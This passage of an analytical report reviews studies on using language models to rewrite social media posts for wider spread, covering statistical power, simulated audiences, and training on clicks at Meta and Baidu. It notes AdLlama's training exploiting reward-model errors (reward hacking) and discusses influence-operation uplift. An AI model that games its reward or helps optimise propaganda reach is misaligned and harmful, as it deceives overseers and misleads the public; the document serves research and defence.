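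Comparing logarithms reduces the influence of the hits. The number of posts needed in each arm is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln(1 + u))²

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm and u the uplift that researchers want to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power. With σ = 1.5 and u = 15%, n is about 1,800 posts per arm.

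Much of the variation comes from differences between accounts. Researchers can compare posts within accounts if each account publishes both kinds. If this removes two thirds of the variance, the test needs about 600 posts per arm.

| Uplift to detect | Posts per arm | Posts per arm, within accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 510 | 170 |
| 15% | 1,800 | 600 |
| 5% | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| 3% | 40,000 | 13,500 |

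The standard deviation, the two-thirds figure and the bell curve are all assumptions. Tan and colleagues' data on identical tweets allow a rough check of the two-thirds figure. A correlation of 0.853 would remove about 85% of the variance, and one of 0.305 only about 30%, though these correlations are for raw counts, not their logarithms. Two thirds is plausible for large accounts that post both versions close together, but optimistic for small ones.

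The last row of the table shows how hard it is to detect a small gain in reach. For a typical cascade, the simple formula for spread implies that a 10% rise in the repost probability adds only about 3% to reach. Detecting that gain takes 40,000 posts per arm if reach varies as much as the assumed repost counts do. The repost probability itself is easier to measure, from reposts and impressions, but researchers then have to use a model to calculate the effect on reach.

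Comparing logarithms also measures the effect on a typical post, whereas an operation that publishes thousands of posts may care more about the total. Suppose a model's rewrites raise median reposts by 10% but make the posts more alike, so that the standard deviation of log reposts falls from 1.5 to 1.4. Total reposts then fall by about 5%, because fewer posts spread widely. Researchers can compare raw averages instead, but under the same assumptions they need between 6,000 and 7,000 posts per arm to detect a 15% difference.

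Posts with no reposts also cause a problem, because zero has no logarithm. A common fix is to add 1 to every count, but then going from zero reposts to one counts as much as going from one to three, and adding a different number would change the estimate. If most posts get no reposts, the logged counts also clearly don't follow a bell curve.

Researchers can instead compare the share of posts that get any reposts at all. If that share is 5%, detecting a rise to 5.75%, again an increase of 15%, takes about 14,000 posts per arm. Comparing repost counts only among posts with at least one repost isn't a fair comparison, because rewriting may lift weak posts from zero reposts to one, and adding them lowers that group's average. Statistical models designed for counts can handle zeros and estimate the ratio of the two arms' averages directly, though they don't remove the influence of a few very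 popular posts.

Better data about the posts may not improve estimates of uplift much. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) studied simulated users, in a setting presumably simpler than the real world. The length and style of the posts, the model that wrote them and the model's persona together explained only about 26% of the variation in comments per post.

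### Posts that compete for the same attention

A user has time for only so many posts. If a rewritten post displaces an unrewritten one from the same experiment in the feed, it gains views that the other loses, and comparing the two counts those views twice.

Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) measured this problem on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform, in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*. The platform randomly assigned half of the creators in the experiment to a new algorithm for distributing promoted videos. The treated creators' videos received 56% of the exposures.

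The same shares can illustrate the effect of rewriting posts. Suppose 100 impressions are available and two equally good posts would get 50 each. If a model improves one of them, the split becomes 56 to 44. An experiment comparing the two posts would give an uplift of 27%, because 56 is 27% more than 44, but the operator's true gain is 12%, from 50 to 56. If everybody used the model, the split would return to 50–50 and nobody would gain. For influence operations the 12% is usually the relevant figure, because one operator's posts are a tiny part of what people see. An experiment comes close to measuring it when its posts are also a tiny part of the feed and rarely compete with one another.

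Competition also changed who watched the videos on Weixin, so treated and untreated videos had different audiences. For one outcome, the simple comparison showed a significant improvement when the new algorithm had made that outcome worse. Zhan and colleagues knew this because they had also split creators and viewers into three isolated groups. Every creator had the new algorithm in the first group and the old one in the second, and they ran the ordinary experiment in the third. Such a split removes competition between the versions, but only the platform can do it, and it takes a lot of engineering and leaves fewer creators and viewers in each group.

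Comparing posts within the same account requires a much smaller sample, but it increases competition between the two versions because both go to the same followers. People who have seen the first may skip the second, and X's ranking lowers the score of an author who appears repeatedly. To reduce this competition, researchers can post each message in only one version, chosen at random, so that the two arms contain different messages, and space the posts out. This is less precise than comparing pairs of posts with the same link, as Tan and colleagues did.

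### Text tuned to the measuring model

If someone uses the same spread estimator or simulated users to choose a text and to score it, the score is not a fair test. Measurements on real audiences don't have this problem.

Suppose a language model writes 20 versions of a post and a spread estimator picks the one it scores highest. Assume the versions' true effects on reposts average zero with a standard deviation of 5%, and the estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 10%. On average, the chosen version will have a predicted uplift of about 21% but a true uplift of only about 4%. The difference is error, because picking the highest score favors versions that the estimator overrates. Trying more versions raises the predicted uplift faster than the true uplift. A language model trained against the estimator's score over thousands of rounds can exploit its errors much more thoroughly.

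Simulated users can be very sensitive to certain changes in a conversation. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict whether a participant in each of 1,821 Reddit conversations about AI models was for or against the AI model under discussion. They then rewrote the last message by someone else and repeated the prediction. Adding arguments that addressed the participant's concerns moved the predicted opinion towards support by an average of 44.8%, while paraphrasing the message moved it by an average of only −4%.

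The simulated users responded more to new arguments than to new phrasing, which is reassuring, and people may well react the same way. But Zhang and colleagues say they measured changes in a model's predictions, not in anyone's opinion. The baseline accuracy of 78% also compares one model prediction with another, because a language model labelled the participants' actual opinions. An operator who optimised messages against these simulated users could score very well without learning anything about the Reddit users.

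Zhao and colleagues' experiment has a mild version of this problem. Some of their rewrites drew on examples of popular posts from the estimator's training data, so the estimator may have given higher scores to texts that resembled those posts. Scoring the final texts with a separate model trained on other data would help, though two models trained on similar posts can make the same mistakes. Testing the texts on people who had no part in choosing them avoids the problem.

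### Barriers to live experiments

Such tests have become harder for outsiders to run, particularly on X. Kurek and colleagues wanted to know how many people followed the accounts they advertised. Follower lists were free and easy to request when X was Twitter, but X's cheaper access plans no longer include them. A plan starting at $42,000 a month appears to, though the researchers couldn't confirm this. They asked the two promoted accounts for their lists instead. The CDC declined, and the science writers' list showed three new followers, so Kurek and colleagues had to use clicks for the main analysis.

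X's tool for showing an advertisement to a chosen list of users stopped working in October 2024 and didn't recover until January 2025, and X didn't explain why. The tool typically found only 8,000 to 9,000 of the 20,000 users on each list. X reported an advertisement's total impressions but not how many different people saw it, so the researchers couldn't measure reach in the strict sense.

Cost was a smaller obstacle. Kurek and colleagues paid $978 for 28,582 impressions, which produced 296 clicks. That is enough to detect large differences but not a 15% uplift. If 1% of impressions lead to a click, detecting a 15% rise takes about 74,000 impressions per arm. Two arms would cost about $5,000 at the same price, and more in practice because some impressions go to the same people.

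Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that open platforms let researchers run experiments without asking the company. Companies such as Meta sometimes work with selected academics, but they decide who gets access. On Bluesky, anyone can build a feed, an app or a moderation service that other people use, so researchers can randomise what their own feed shows and observe real users in a real network.

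They can also record exposure, which most studies of existing posts lack. The operators of a Bluesky feed of academic papers log when users open the feed and which posts Bluesky requests. With these logs, *Paper Skygest* (2026) shows that users are much more likely to like or repost a post near the top of the feed. An experiment on wording would have to randomise position as well, or researchers could mistake the effect of position for an effect of wording.

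The main limit is audience size. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) counts 88,302 custom feeds on Bluesky. Only 56% have any subscribers, and of those, the median feed has three and fewer than 3% have more than 100. The analysis of the academic feed used 1,046 reposts, all made within 30 seconds of a user opening the feed. Detecting a 15% difference in the repost rate takes roughly 1,600 reposts across both arms, so even an established feed might need a long time to collect enough. Subscribers to a researcher's feed are also unlikely to be typical of the public.

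### Consent and experimental propaganda

A live test of how well AI spreads propaganda would require showing propaganda to people. With two arms of 1,800 posts each, the researchers would publish 3,600 propaganda posts. The experiment would itself be an influence operation if the accounts hid who ran them.

Asking for consent beforehand tells people that they are looking at a test, which probably changes what they repost. In many psychology experiments, researchers explain a deception afterwards, but that is difficult here because reposts carry the text to people outside the experiment, whom the researchers may be unable to identify or contact. The versions that spread best also reach the most people who never agreed to take part. Researchers can delete the posts afterwards, but people will already have read them.

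One argument for such tests is that operators already experiment on the public and will learn what works whether or not academics do. Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that platforms also run large experiments on their users, usually without disclosing them. Without live tests, defenders have to rely on simulations with the weaknesses described above. This is a good argument for measuring uplift on real platforms but a much weaker one for deceiving people about politics, because researchers can study how wording affects reposts using true messages from a named sender.

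Kurek and colleagues' test is close to that model. Their university's ethics board approved it, the advertisements promoted genuine health sources, and users could easily ignore them. The users hadn't signed up for a study, but the worst likely result was seeing an unwanted advertisement. Researchers who need political content can show it in a special feed to volunteers who have agreed to see test posts, and block reposts from reaching anyone else. This measures only the first decision to repost, so researchers must model the rest of the cascade.

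These restrictions make the results harder to generalize. A result for health advertisements may not carry over to a post that spreads because it makes people angry, and volunteers who expect test posts may be more careful than other users. Publishing the results is also risky because a study that identifies the most effective way to rewrite propaganda helps the people who produce it. Researchers can reduce that risk by reporting the effect size and test design while withholding the prompts and the best-performing texts.

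## Prompting a language model to rewrite posts for wider spread

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a language model can reword an ordinary user's post so that it spreads further through a follower network. They had three language models rewrite Weibo posts under eight kinds of instructions, then predicted the spread of each rewritten post with their spread estimator. The predicted spread rose in all 24 combinations of model and instruction, by between 0.86% and 21.79%. All the reposting was simulated, so the value of these percentages depends on how the researchers built the estimator.

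### The Weibo data and the repost formula

The posts come from a public collection that covers 1,776,950 users between 28 September and 29 October 2012, according to Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepInf*. Its 300,000 cascades are popular ones, according to *A Jump Stochastic Differential Equation Approach for Influence Prediction* (2018), so the collection favours successful posts. Zhao and colleagues narrowed it further by starting with the users who wrote the 20 most reposted posts. They added the people who had reposted those users and the people those users had reposted, then expanded the enlarged group in the same way. They kept only posts with at least five reposts inside the resulting network, which left 13,863 users and 6,112 posts. This is a busy part of Weibo, where most people are probably only a few connections from a very popular user. The five-repost minimum also excludes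 nearly everything that people post.

The estimator uses 32 numbers each for the reader, the author and the text, and it learns the users' numbers from past reposts. For the text, it relies on a ready-made sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences into numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The encoder produces 512 numbers, and a small neural network condenses them to 32. The probability that a reader reposts the text is then

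p = σ(r₁t₁a₁ + r₂t₂a₂ + … + r₃₂t₃₂a₃₂)

where r, t and a are the numbers for the reader, text and author, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns any total into a probability. A total of zero gives 50%.

Suppose each reader, author and text had only two values, the first for humour and the second for politics. (The real values have no such labels.) A reader with the values 2 and −1 likes jokes and dislikes politics. If the author's values are 1 and 1 and the text's are 1 and 1.5, the total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the reader reposts with a probability of 62%. A funnier version of the text, with the values 1.2 and 1.5, raises this to 71%. The same rewording has no effect on a reader with the values 0 and 1, who cares only about politics and reposts with a probability of 82% either way.

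The correct answer is 1 for a user who reposted the post and 0 for a follower who didn't. Training adjusts the users' numbers and the small neural networks to reduce the average squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer, while the sentence encoder stays fixed.

The formula gives each user the same list of numbers as a reader and as an author, so swapping the two doesn't change the total. If a fan is very likely to repost a film star's text, the star is just as likely to repost the same text from the fan. Where a star follows a fan back, the simulation probably has the star repost the fan far too often.

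To estimate spread from the probabilities, Zhao and colleagues ran the independent cascade model 20 times for each post and averaged the number of sharers. The original posts averaged 121.92 sharers.

### Eight kinds of instructions

The simplest strategy was to ask the model for a more engaging version of the post that kept its core message. Two others added examples of popular and unpopular posts. One used the same examples every time, and the other used examples similar to the post being rewritten. Three added posts without indicating how popular they were, drawn from the whole dataset, from what the author's audience had shared, or from what the best-connected members of that audience had shared. The last two replaced the posts with a short summary of the audience's interests, which a language model wrote from a sample of posts that audience members had shared.

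The language models were Microsoft's Phi-2 and Phi-3 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. The table shows the increase in predicted spread compared with the original posts.

| What the model received besides the post | Phi-2 | Phi-3 | Mistral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain request) | 0.86% | 15.18% | 14.16% | 10.07% |
| Popular and unpopular posts, always the same | 12.99% | 19.13% | 16.20% | 16.11% |
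| Popular and unpopular posts, similar to the original | 9.88% | 18.79% | 14.27% | 14.31% |
| Posts from the whole dataset | 11.37% | 21.79% | 19.27% | 17.48% |
| Posts the audience had shared | 12.06% | 20.32% | 16.37% | 16.25% |
| Posts the best-connected audience members had shared | 8.17% | 18.67% | 15.39% | 14.08% |
| Summary of interests, audience sampled evenly | 7.81% | 18.87% | 17.69% | 14.79% |
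| Summary of interests, weighted towards well-connected users | 5.81% | 17.65% | 14.14% | 12.53% |

Two of these averages differ from the published ones. Zhao and colleagues report 10.73% for the plain request and 16.77% for the fixed examples, but their three results for each strategy average 10.07% and 16.11%. Both published figures are 0.66 percentage points too high, so the two errors may have the same cause. Correcting the second error moves the fixed examples from second place to third, behind the posts the audience had shared.

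Phi-3 had the largest gain under every strategy, although Mistral is nearly twice as large. Phi-2, the smallest and oldest of the three, gained almost nothing with a plain request but gained 13% when the prompt included examples.

Zhao and colleagues also tested rewrites tailored to individual readers. For each of 20 posts, they picked 20 of the author's followers at random and gave the model some posts that each follower had shared before. The average repost probability rose for 14 of the 20 posts (70%) with Phi-2, 18 (90%) with Phi-3 and 17 (85%) with Mistral. With so few posts, the 95% confidence interval for Phi-2 runs from about 46% to 88%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. The test also doesn't measure how much the probability rose.

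Zhao and colleagues divided authors into three equal groups by follower count. The group with the most followers generally gained the most from rewriting, both in percentage terms and in number of sharers. With Phi-3, the group with the fewest followers also gained more than the middle group. The researchers warn that a rewriting tool could widen the gap between popular and unpopular authors. For an influence operation, rewriting would be a poor substitute for an established account, because even a 20% gain adds few sharers when a post has only a handful to begin with.

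### Whether it helps to know the audience

Zhao and colleagues conclude that information about the network of a post's author increases spread, because every strategy that used it beat the plain request. However, the strategy with the largest average gain used no such information. It prompted the model with posts from the whole dataset and raised predicted spread by 17.48%, compared with 16.25% for posts from the author's audience. Phi-2 was the only model that did better with the audience's posts, by less than a percentage point.

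The other strategies follow the same pattern. Fixed examples did better than examples chosen to resemble the post, posts from the general audience did better than posts from its best-connected members, and evenly sampled summaries did better than weighted ones. Counting each model separately, the less targeted strategy did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In one result that favors targeting, weighted summaries did better than even ones when Zhao and colleagues included people beyond the author's direct followers, though the posts of well-connected users became less useful.

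The most likely explanation is that the models needed examples of any kind. Weibo posts are mostly in Chinese, the instructions were in English, and Phi-2 in particular was trained mainly on English text. Three real posts, regardless of who shared them, show a model what language, length and tone to use. They may also make the rewrite resemble the estimator's training data, and that alone could raise the rewrite's score.

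Knowing the audience may still help. Everyone in the dataset belongs to the same dense network, so even a random post from it gives some information about what the author's followers like. A fairer test would take authors with very different audiences and swap the examples between them. If a gardener's posts gained as much from football fans' favourites as from gardeners', the network information would add nothing.

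An experiment with people suggests that tailoring can matter when an audience strongly objects to the original. Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025), in *Using Generative AI to Increase Skeptics' Engagement with Climate Science*, showed 2,000 Americans headlines in a mock social media feed. Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, had rewritten some of the headlines to avoid putting off people who doubt climate change. Sceptics' upvote rate was 11 percentage points higher for the rewritten headlines, while the rewriting had no significant effect on believers. But the experiment did not include, for comparison, headlines that Llama 3 had simply made more engaging, and an upvote in a mock feed is a much smaller commitment than a repost under one's own name.

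### Whether the message survives

A rewrite that spreads widely is of little use to an influence operation if it no longer makes the operation's point. Zhao and colleagues told the models to keep the core message but don't report checking whether the models did. This omission is serious because the estimator receives only the output of a sentence encoder, which is designed to give similar numbers to sentences that mean the same thing.

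Other researchers use these encoders to measure whether meaning has changed. Pillai, Fokkens and van Atteveldt (2025), in *Engagement-driven Persona Prompting for Rewriting News Tweets*, had language models rewrite Dutch news tweets and compared the versions with an encoder from the same family as Zhao and colleagues'. They treated closer numbers as a sign that the rewrite had kept more of the meaning. By that measure, a rewrite that preserved the meaning perfectly would have the same numbers as the original, and Zhao and colleagues' estimator would predict no gain. In practice, the numbers also reflect some tone and style, so part of the predicted gain may well come from better wording, and the rest may come from changes in what the post is about.

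*From Latent Influence to Language* (Lei, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger predicted gains tend to come with larger changes in content. For an audience of film fans, a plain request to GPT-4o raised the predicted score by 0.55%, and the rewrites had a similarity to the original of 0.87 out of 1. The paper's own method raised the score by 16.51%, with a similarity of 0.78. One of the test texts was an advertisement for retirement planning in which 89% of clients felt more confident within 30 days. In one rewrite the 89% felt "calmer and more confident", and in another they felt "empowered". Both rewrites made the survey result more attractive by changing what clients had reported. That might not matter to an operation that doesn't care about accuracy, but it would be a problem for one that wants to make a precise accusation.

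Human checks of rewrites have had mixed results. Two Dutch speakers rated 150 of Pillai and colleagues' rewrites at an average of 4.3 out of 5 for preserving content. But in Bago and colleagues' study, a professional fact-checker rejected 19 of 47 rewritten headlines as not accurate or relevant enough, though the researchers had deliberately set a high bar. Meaning may be hardest to preserve in political posts. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, report that language models consistently changed the direction of posts on contested topics, even when told to preserve the meaning. An operator would have to read every rewrite to catch these changes, which would reduce the labour saved.

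### Inflated probabilities and missing error margins

Keeping only two non-reposters per post probably inflates the estimator's probabilities greatly. In the full Weibo data, Qiu and colleagues counted about 300 cases of a user not reposting for every case of a user reposting. Every post in Zhao and colleagues' training data had at least five reposters, so reposters made up at least 71% of the cases.

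A standard correction for this kind of sampling multiplies the predicted odds by the share of non-reposters that the sample kept, but Zhao and colleagues don't mention making any correction. If a post has five reposters and non-reposters outnumber them 300 to 1, there are 1,500 non-reposters. The sample kept two of them, or one in 750, so a predicted probability of 50% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.13%. The ratio is probably lower in Zhao and colleagues' denser network, but even at 30 to 1 the true probability would be only 1.3%.

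The true gains could be smaller or larger than the published ones. Inflated probabilities can exaggerate gains because they produce long cascades, which react strongly to small changes. In the simple formula for spread, 122 sharers correspond to an R of 0.992, and at that value a rise of just 0.12% in the repost probability is enough to produce the largest average gain in the table. The same rise would have almost no effect on an ordinary cascade. But inflation can also hide improvements, because a high probability has less room to rise. If a rewrite takes a predicted probability from 50% to 55%, the improvement appears to be 10% but is 22% after the correction. Which effect is larger depends on the shape of the simulated cascades, and Zhao and colleagues report only their average size.

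The estimator's success on past posts is less impressive than it appears. Zhao and colleagues compared it with rules that gave every follower link the same probability, between 10% and 60%. A ratio of 300 to 1 implies a probability of about 0.3%, so those probabilities may have been far too high for the rules to do well. A more sensible rule, which lowered the probability for people who follow many accounts, missed more of the users who reposted than the estimator did, but a larger share of the users it picked had actually reposted.

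None of this tests the estimator on text written by language models. It was trained on posts that people wrote in 2012, when hardly anyone had seen the polished style of a chatbot, so the data can't show whether that style appeals to readers or makes them scroll past. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation leaves out recommendations and suggest adding the links that a recommender system creates.

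Neither the results nor the appendix includes standard errors or confidence intervals. Twenty simulations per post is a small number, though averaging over many posts reduces the noise. If the standard deviation of a single simulated cascade's size equals its mean, and the comparison used all of the roughly 1,220 test posts, then simulation noise alone gives the difference between two strategies a standard error of about 1.1 sharers. Phi-2's gain from the plain request was 1.05 sharers. Most of the other gains are too large for simulation noise to explain, but the gaps between neighbouring strategies are not much larger than the noise.

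Language models also add noise because they produce a different text each time. Lei and colleagues ran their experiment three times. For an audience interested in SpaceX, the plain request raised the predicted score by an average of 2.72%, with a standard deviation of 2.01 percentage points, so a single run could easily have shown a gain of 1% or 5%.

### Small models and possible misuse

The three models have between 2.7 and 7 billion parameters, which was small even when Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, and they are very old by the standards of late 2026. The whole experiment ran on a single gaming graphics card. If the gains are real, almost any operator could have achieved them without paying for access to a model or leaving a record with its developer.

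Zhao and colleagues also tried Meta's Llama 2 but left it out because it often refused to rewrite the posts, which they attributed to its strong ethical constraints. The refusals had little practical importance, since three other models rewrote them.

The researchers present the method as a tool for well-meaning users but concede that others could use it to spread misinformation. They think malicious users may already have similar strategies, and that simulating them is a first step towards countermeasures. They also argue that detection alone isn't enough, because even a small share of undetected posts adds up when misinformation is cheap to produce. They list the lack of any countermeasure in their own work as a limitation.

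Asking a chatbot for a catchier version of a post is an obvious idea, so describing it probably doesn't help an operator much. The benefit to defenders is also modest for now, because to prepare for such posts they would need to know which rewrites spread among real people, and the study can't show that.

### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model or on live accounts. The closest follow-ups, by a group at Tongji University, used somewhat larger models and posts from X. In *Designed to Spread*, Qian, Lei and colleagues (2025) rewrote tweets about the Paris Olympics with GPT-4, and Lei and colleagues followed with GPT-4o. Both studies include a plain request and one with examples of posts that score high or low with the intended audience.

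| Study | Text to be rewritten | Plain request | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, average of three models | Weibo posts | 10.07% | 14.31–16.11% |
| Qian and colleagues | Tweets about the Olympics | 14.03% | 13.43% |
| Lei and colleagues, film audience | Advertisements by GPT-5 | 0.55% | 1.30% |
| Lei and colleagues, SpaceX audience | Advertisements by GPT-5 | 2.72% | 6.91% |

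The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues predict a number of sharers, while the Tongji group predicts how readily a message passes between pairs of users in an audience, without simulating a cascade. Still, examples made no difference in Qian and colleagues' study, and in Lei and colleagues' study they did little better than detailed instructions that didn't mention the audience, which gave gains of 1.15% and 5.44%. GPT-4o's plain rewrites also gained much less than Phi-3's, even though GPT-4o is far more capable.

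The starting text probably explains much of this. Both studies tested on the 40 lowest-scoring texts out of 200. Qian and colleagues drew theirs from tweets, where almost any change would help. Lei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to improve advertisements already written by GPT-5, a newer model, which left little room for improvement. An operator who writes badly may therefore see gains like those in the first two rows, while one who already uses a good model may see almost none from a second pass.

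In another experiment, Lei and colleagues made the same plain request six times for the film audience and ten times for the SpaceX audience, then kept the version that their estimator scored highest. Choosing the best version raised the predicted gain from 0.55% to 7.96% for the film audience and from 2.72% to 23.84% for the SpaceX audience. Some of the increase is probably error, because they used the same estimator to choose the version and to predict its gain.

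Pillai and colleagues' predictions are even harder to believe. They trained a classifier to recognise tweets in the top quarter for engagement, adjusted for the newspaper's following. With the best instructions, GPT-4o's casual rewrites moved 67% of low-engagement tweets into the predicted high category, and even its dry, factual rewrites moved 56%. If changing the tone could put most ordinary news tweets in the top quarter, newspapers would have discovered it long ago. In the best-scoring strategies, the model also received the classifier's prediction for its first attempt before trying again. Pillai and colleagues themselves call predicting engagement "still speculative".

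Human judgments point in the same direction as the simulations but don't measure the size of the effect. In Qian and colleagues' survey, 100 X users chose which of two versions of a tweet they would rather share, and picked the rewrite 64% of the time. Those rewrites came from a method trained on the estimator's scores, not from a plain prompt. The participants also had to choose one, whereas on X they would usually have shared neither. In Aldous, Salminen and colleagues' *Understanding user engagement with cross-platform social media content* (2026), 892 people judged 30 pairs of GPT-4 and human-written posts. They preferred GPT-4's, but less clearly for the short posts on X and Instagram, which most resemble those in Zhao and colleagues' data.

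*AI in Writing* (August 2026) describes a live trial in which a single author plans 468 posts on LinkedIn and X, choosing at random whether to write each one alone, edit it with AI or leave the whole draft to AI. Editing with AI is close to Zhao and colleagues' plain request. The trial should end in April 2027, but it may be too small to settle the matter. To be reliably detected, a rise in the engagement rate would have to be from 3% to at least 3.8%, a 27% increase that exceeds any gain in Zhao and colleagues' simulations. The main outcome is also engagement per impression, and impressions are only a secondary measure.

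## Training language models on audience response

Unlike prompting, training changes a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine which words it produces, so the model writes differently even in response to the same short request. Training can also draw on much more evidence than a prompt. Zhao and colleagues' prompts contained a few example posts, whereas Meta trained an advertising model on about 7 million comparisons between texts.

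Training on audience response usually works like this:

1. Developers collect texts together with people's reactions to them.
2. They either pick out the most successful texts or fit a reward model, which scores any text by how well it should do.
3. They adjust the language model so that it becomes more likely to write texts like the winners, or texts with high scores.

A reward model usually learns from pairs of texts that competed on similar terms, such as two headlines for one article. It gives each text a score r, and the predicted probability that text 1 beats text 2 is

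P = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the function that Zhao and colleagues' estimator also uses to turn a total into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the real winners. Because only the difference counts, the scores rank texts but don't predict how many more reactions the better one will get.

*PopALM* (Yu, Li and Xu, 2024) was an early attempt to use popularity as the reward. The goal was to predict how the public would react to news, so the model wrote replies to Weibo posts rather than original posts. The reward model learned from pairs of replies to the same post, one of which had more likes. Likes are a noisy signal because they also depend on who wrote a reply and when. To reduce the noise, Yu and colleagues had the language model write several replies to each post and trained it only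 on the highest-scoring third. This treats a low score as a sign of noise, though the reply may just be dull. The trained models' replies overlapped more with the real top replies, and human raters preferred them too, but nobody posted them to test whether they would get likes.

### Meta's test with advertisers

Facebook's advertising software includes a tool that suggests rewordings of an advertiser's text. Advertisers can edit or ignore the suggestions, and they can run up to five versions of an ad. At first the tool used a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters that Meta had trained to imitate good ads. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained an improved imitation model further on clicks and called the result AdLlama.

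Jiang and colleagues took their data from an older feature that lets advertisers test several of their own texts for one ad. They built about 7 million pairs of ads with the same picture, title and targeting but different main text. The winner in each pair was the text with the higher click-through rate, the share of impressions that lead to a click.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner only about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, partly because the labels are unreliable. The researchers required at least 2,000 impressions per text. At that minimum, a click-through rate of 3% gives 60 clicks, give or take about 8. A text that is really 10% better would therefore still lose the comparison about 29% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would agree with the labels on only 71% of such pairs. The older feature also looks for the best version while the ad is running,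 so the two texts may not have reached the same kinds of people. A weak reward model can still be useful, because the language model only has to learn tendencies that hold on average across millions of ads.

The training then maximised the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

where x is the advertiser's text, y is the rewrite and r is the reward model's score. KL measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the model it started from, and β and α set the strength of the two penalties. Without the length penalty, the ads tended to become too long.

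The score rose reliably during training, but the ads eventually became irrelevant or repetitive. The model had begun to exploit the reward model's errors, a problem called reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose a version of the model using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgments.

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or the imitation model. Together they created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13%. Without adjusting for the advertisers' past results, the rate was 3.04% with the imitation model and 3.44% with AdLlama, a rise of 13%. The test is good evidence that training on clicks raises the click-through rate,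 but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The study shows much less about reach. Advertisers buy impressions, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in the number delivered. Clicking on an ad is also a different decision from reposting a post to one's own followers. If training on reposts raised the repost probability by the same 6.7%, a typical cascade, with an R of 0.23, would have about 2% more sharers under the simple formula for spread.

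The 6.7% also doesn't measure uplift over human writing, because both groups had a model. Meta didn't randomise the texts; advertisers chose and edited what they ran. The result covers all the new ads they created to prompt an immediate action, including any without AI-written text, which probably dilute the effect. The gain for the AI-written texts alone may therefore have been larger.

Another difference works in the opposite direction. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations (an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8) but did not create more ads. Facebook favours the versions that perform best, so each extra version is another chance to find a good one. If the click-through rates of an ad's versions vary with a standard deviation of 10%, and Facebook always finds the best, going from four versions to five raises the expected rate by about 1.2%. With a standard deviation of 30%,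 the gain is about 3%. The extra variations may explain part of the 6.7%, though probably not all of it.

### Headlines in a recommended feed

A test at the Chinese technology company Baidu is more relevant to reach, because nobody paid for the impressions. In *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write several headlines for each item in a feed with about 100 million daily users. They trained the reward model on 8 million pairs of headlines with clearly different click-through rates. The full reward also favoured headlines that were faithful to the item, differed from the original and together covered a range of angles. The researchers tested four systems against the original headlines.

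| System | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Model trained to imitate successful headlines | −1.50% |
| The same, with selection by live clicks | +1.37% |
| Model trained with the reward, with selection by live clicks | +2.28% |
| Model trained with the reward, with a headline chosen for each user | +2.57% |

Training the model to imitate winning headlines produced worse headlines than editors had written. Most of the improvement came from testing several headlines on real users and keeping those that got clicks. Training with the reward added only about 0.9 percentage points. An operator could do a crude version of this selection with human-written posts.

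The full system also increased what Chen and colleagues call effective impressions by 0.79%. This small increase is the closest any of these live tests came to showing a gain in reach. Chen and colleagues give no error margins, although a platform of this size can usually measure small effects precisely. An influence operation couldn't copy the system on someone else's platform because it couldn't choose a different headline for each reader there.

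### Training without a platform's data

Meta and Baidu can tell who saw a text and ignored it, but an outside operator usually sees only public reactions, and most accounts get few of them.

In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) tried to train a language model on public data. Their prototype collects Bluesky posts that link to the same article, which gives it several attempts at one writing task. From each post's engagement, it subtracts the author's average on recent posts with links, typically the last five. This only partly corrects for the size of an author's following. An account that averages 1,000 reactions earns 100 points for doing 10% better, while an account that averages 10 earns only 10 points for doubling its engagement. The reward for a new post depends on how closely it resembles a successful old one, with a penalty for copying. Krishnan and Evans left a full evaluation to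 future work, so there is no evidence yet that the model's posts get more engagement.

Developers can also train a model of the audience and use its predictions as the reward. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that predicts a user's likes, shares and dislikes from their history. Its data came from 636 million reactions by 2.5 million users, so this approach also requires a platform's records.

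It is much cheaper to simulate the audience with a language model. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* for three tasks: selling products, winning votes and getting likes on social media. They trained two openly available models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and each training run took one or two hours on one data-centre chip. They also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task but accepted the other two.

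### Posts trained on simulated likes

For the social media task, the models wrote posts about news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with instructions to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts". GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 users with short biographies, some of them unusual, such as that of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each user read two posts about the same article, commented on them and chose one to like.

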